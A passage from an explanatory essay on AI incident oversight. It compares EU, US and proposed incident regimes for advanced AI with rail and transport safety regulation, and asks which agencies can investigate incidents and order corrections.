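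The AI Office may not use this power quickly. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, almost as long as the interval between the two 737 MAX crashes. Member states had until August 2026 to set up their own authorities, and enforcement in each country has to wait until they do. Gardhouse and colleagues expect divided responsibility and a shortage of technical staff to slow the supervision of agents.

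In the United States, oversight depends on the product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cover self-driving cars, but not chatbots or office agents. California's emergency office receives incident reports but cannot recall a model, so the developer, or lawyers in a later court case, must do much of the detailed investigation.

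Outsiders also cannot tell who does this work inside the companies. Carlucci and colleagues combined developers' published safety frameworks with other public sources to describe a typical advanced AI company. They could not find a named person or team responsible for reporting incidents or for pausing a model. The documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately.

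Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

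In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a much stronger system for the United States. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find serious software flaws, and an amateur then used it to find one, that would be an incident even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

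The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, study the model and find the cause. It could also order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, not only the one that reported the incident. Ortega modelled the investigation partly on the NTSB and the power to require changes partly on the Federal Aviation Administration, and gave both roles to one agency.

| Body | What it covers | Can it require a correction? |
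|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Transport accidents, including those involving automated cars | No, it only recommends |
| NHTSA | Cars | Yes |
| California's emergency office | Incidents involving the most advanced models | No |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models and many systems built on them | Yes |
| Ortega's proposed agency | Advanced models that may threaten national security | Yes, across the industry |
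| Koonin's proposed supervisor | Advanced AI developers in the United States | Yes |

Combining the two jobs would prevent a stalemate like the one between the NTSB and the FRA over PTC. It would also bring back the conflict of interest that led Congress to make the NTSB independent in 1974. If a safeguard failed after the agency had approved or ordered it, the agency would investigate its own decision. An agency that can impose expensive changes will also face pressure to justify their cost, as the FRA did, and may become more cautious in its conclusions. Koonin's supervisor would work confidentially, which might make companies more candid but would give up the publicity the NTSB relies on.

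A separate investigator with the right to a public answer would avoid some of these problems. It could publish its findings and recommendations, and the regulator would have to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal by a fixed date. This would not guarantee a retrofit, but it would make a long delay harder to hide. Ortega's system would also not cover many ordinary dangers, since a chatbot that harms a teenager or an agent that empties a customer's bank account does not threaten national security.

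### How closely AI law resembles rail law

The exemption for old systems is the closest parallel to the rail case, but it is less justified for AI than it was for rail. Article 111(2) does not distinguish between a hosted hiring program, which its provider can correct centrally, and software sealed inside a machine. Exempting only systems that are hard to update would have followed the rail argument more closely.

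Missing standards are also a weaker reason for delay than PTC's technical problems were. Unlike a railroad installing PTC, an AI provider can usually make its own system safer without waiting for other companies. Without a standard, it can't be sure its work will satisfy a regulator, but the EU could have dealt with that by starting the duties on time and limiting fines until the standards were ready.

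No AI regulator yet has a settled cost-benefit test like the FRA's. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a company has broken the rules, so its first cases may show how much weight it gives to the cost of a correction. In the United States, that question does not yet arise for most AI systems, because no regulator has clear power to order a correction. If Congress created an AI investigator without a regulator that had this power, the investigator's recommendations would go straight to the companies, which could leave them unanswered for years, as Tesla did with the NTSB's.
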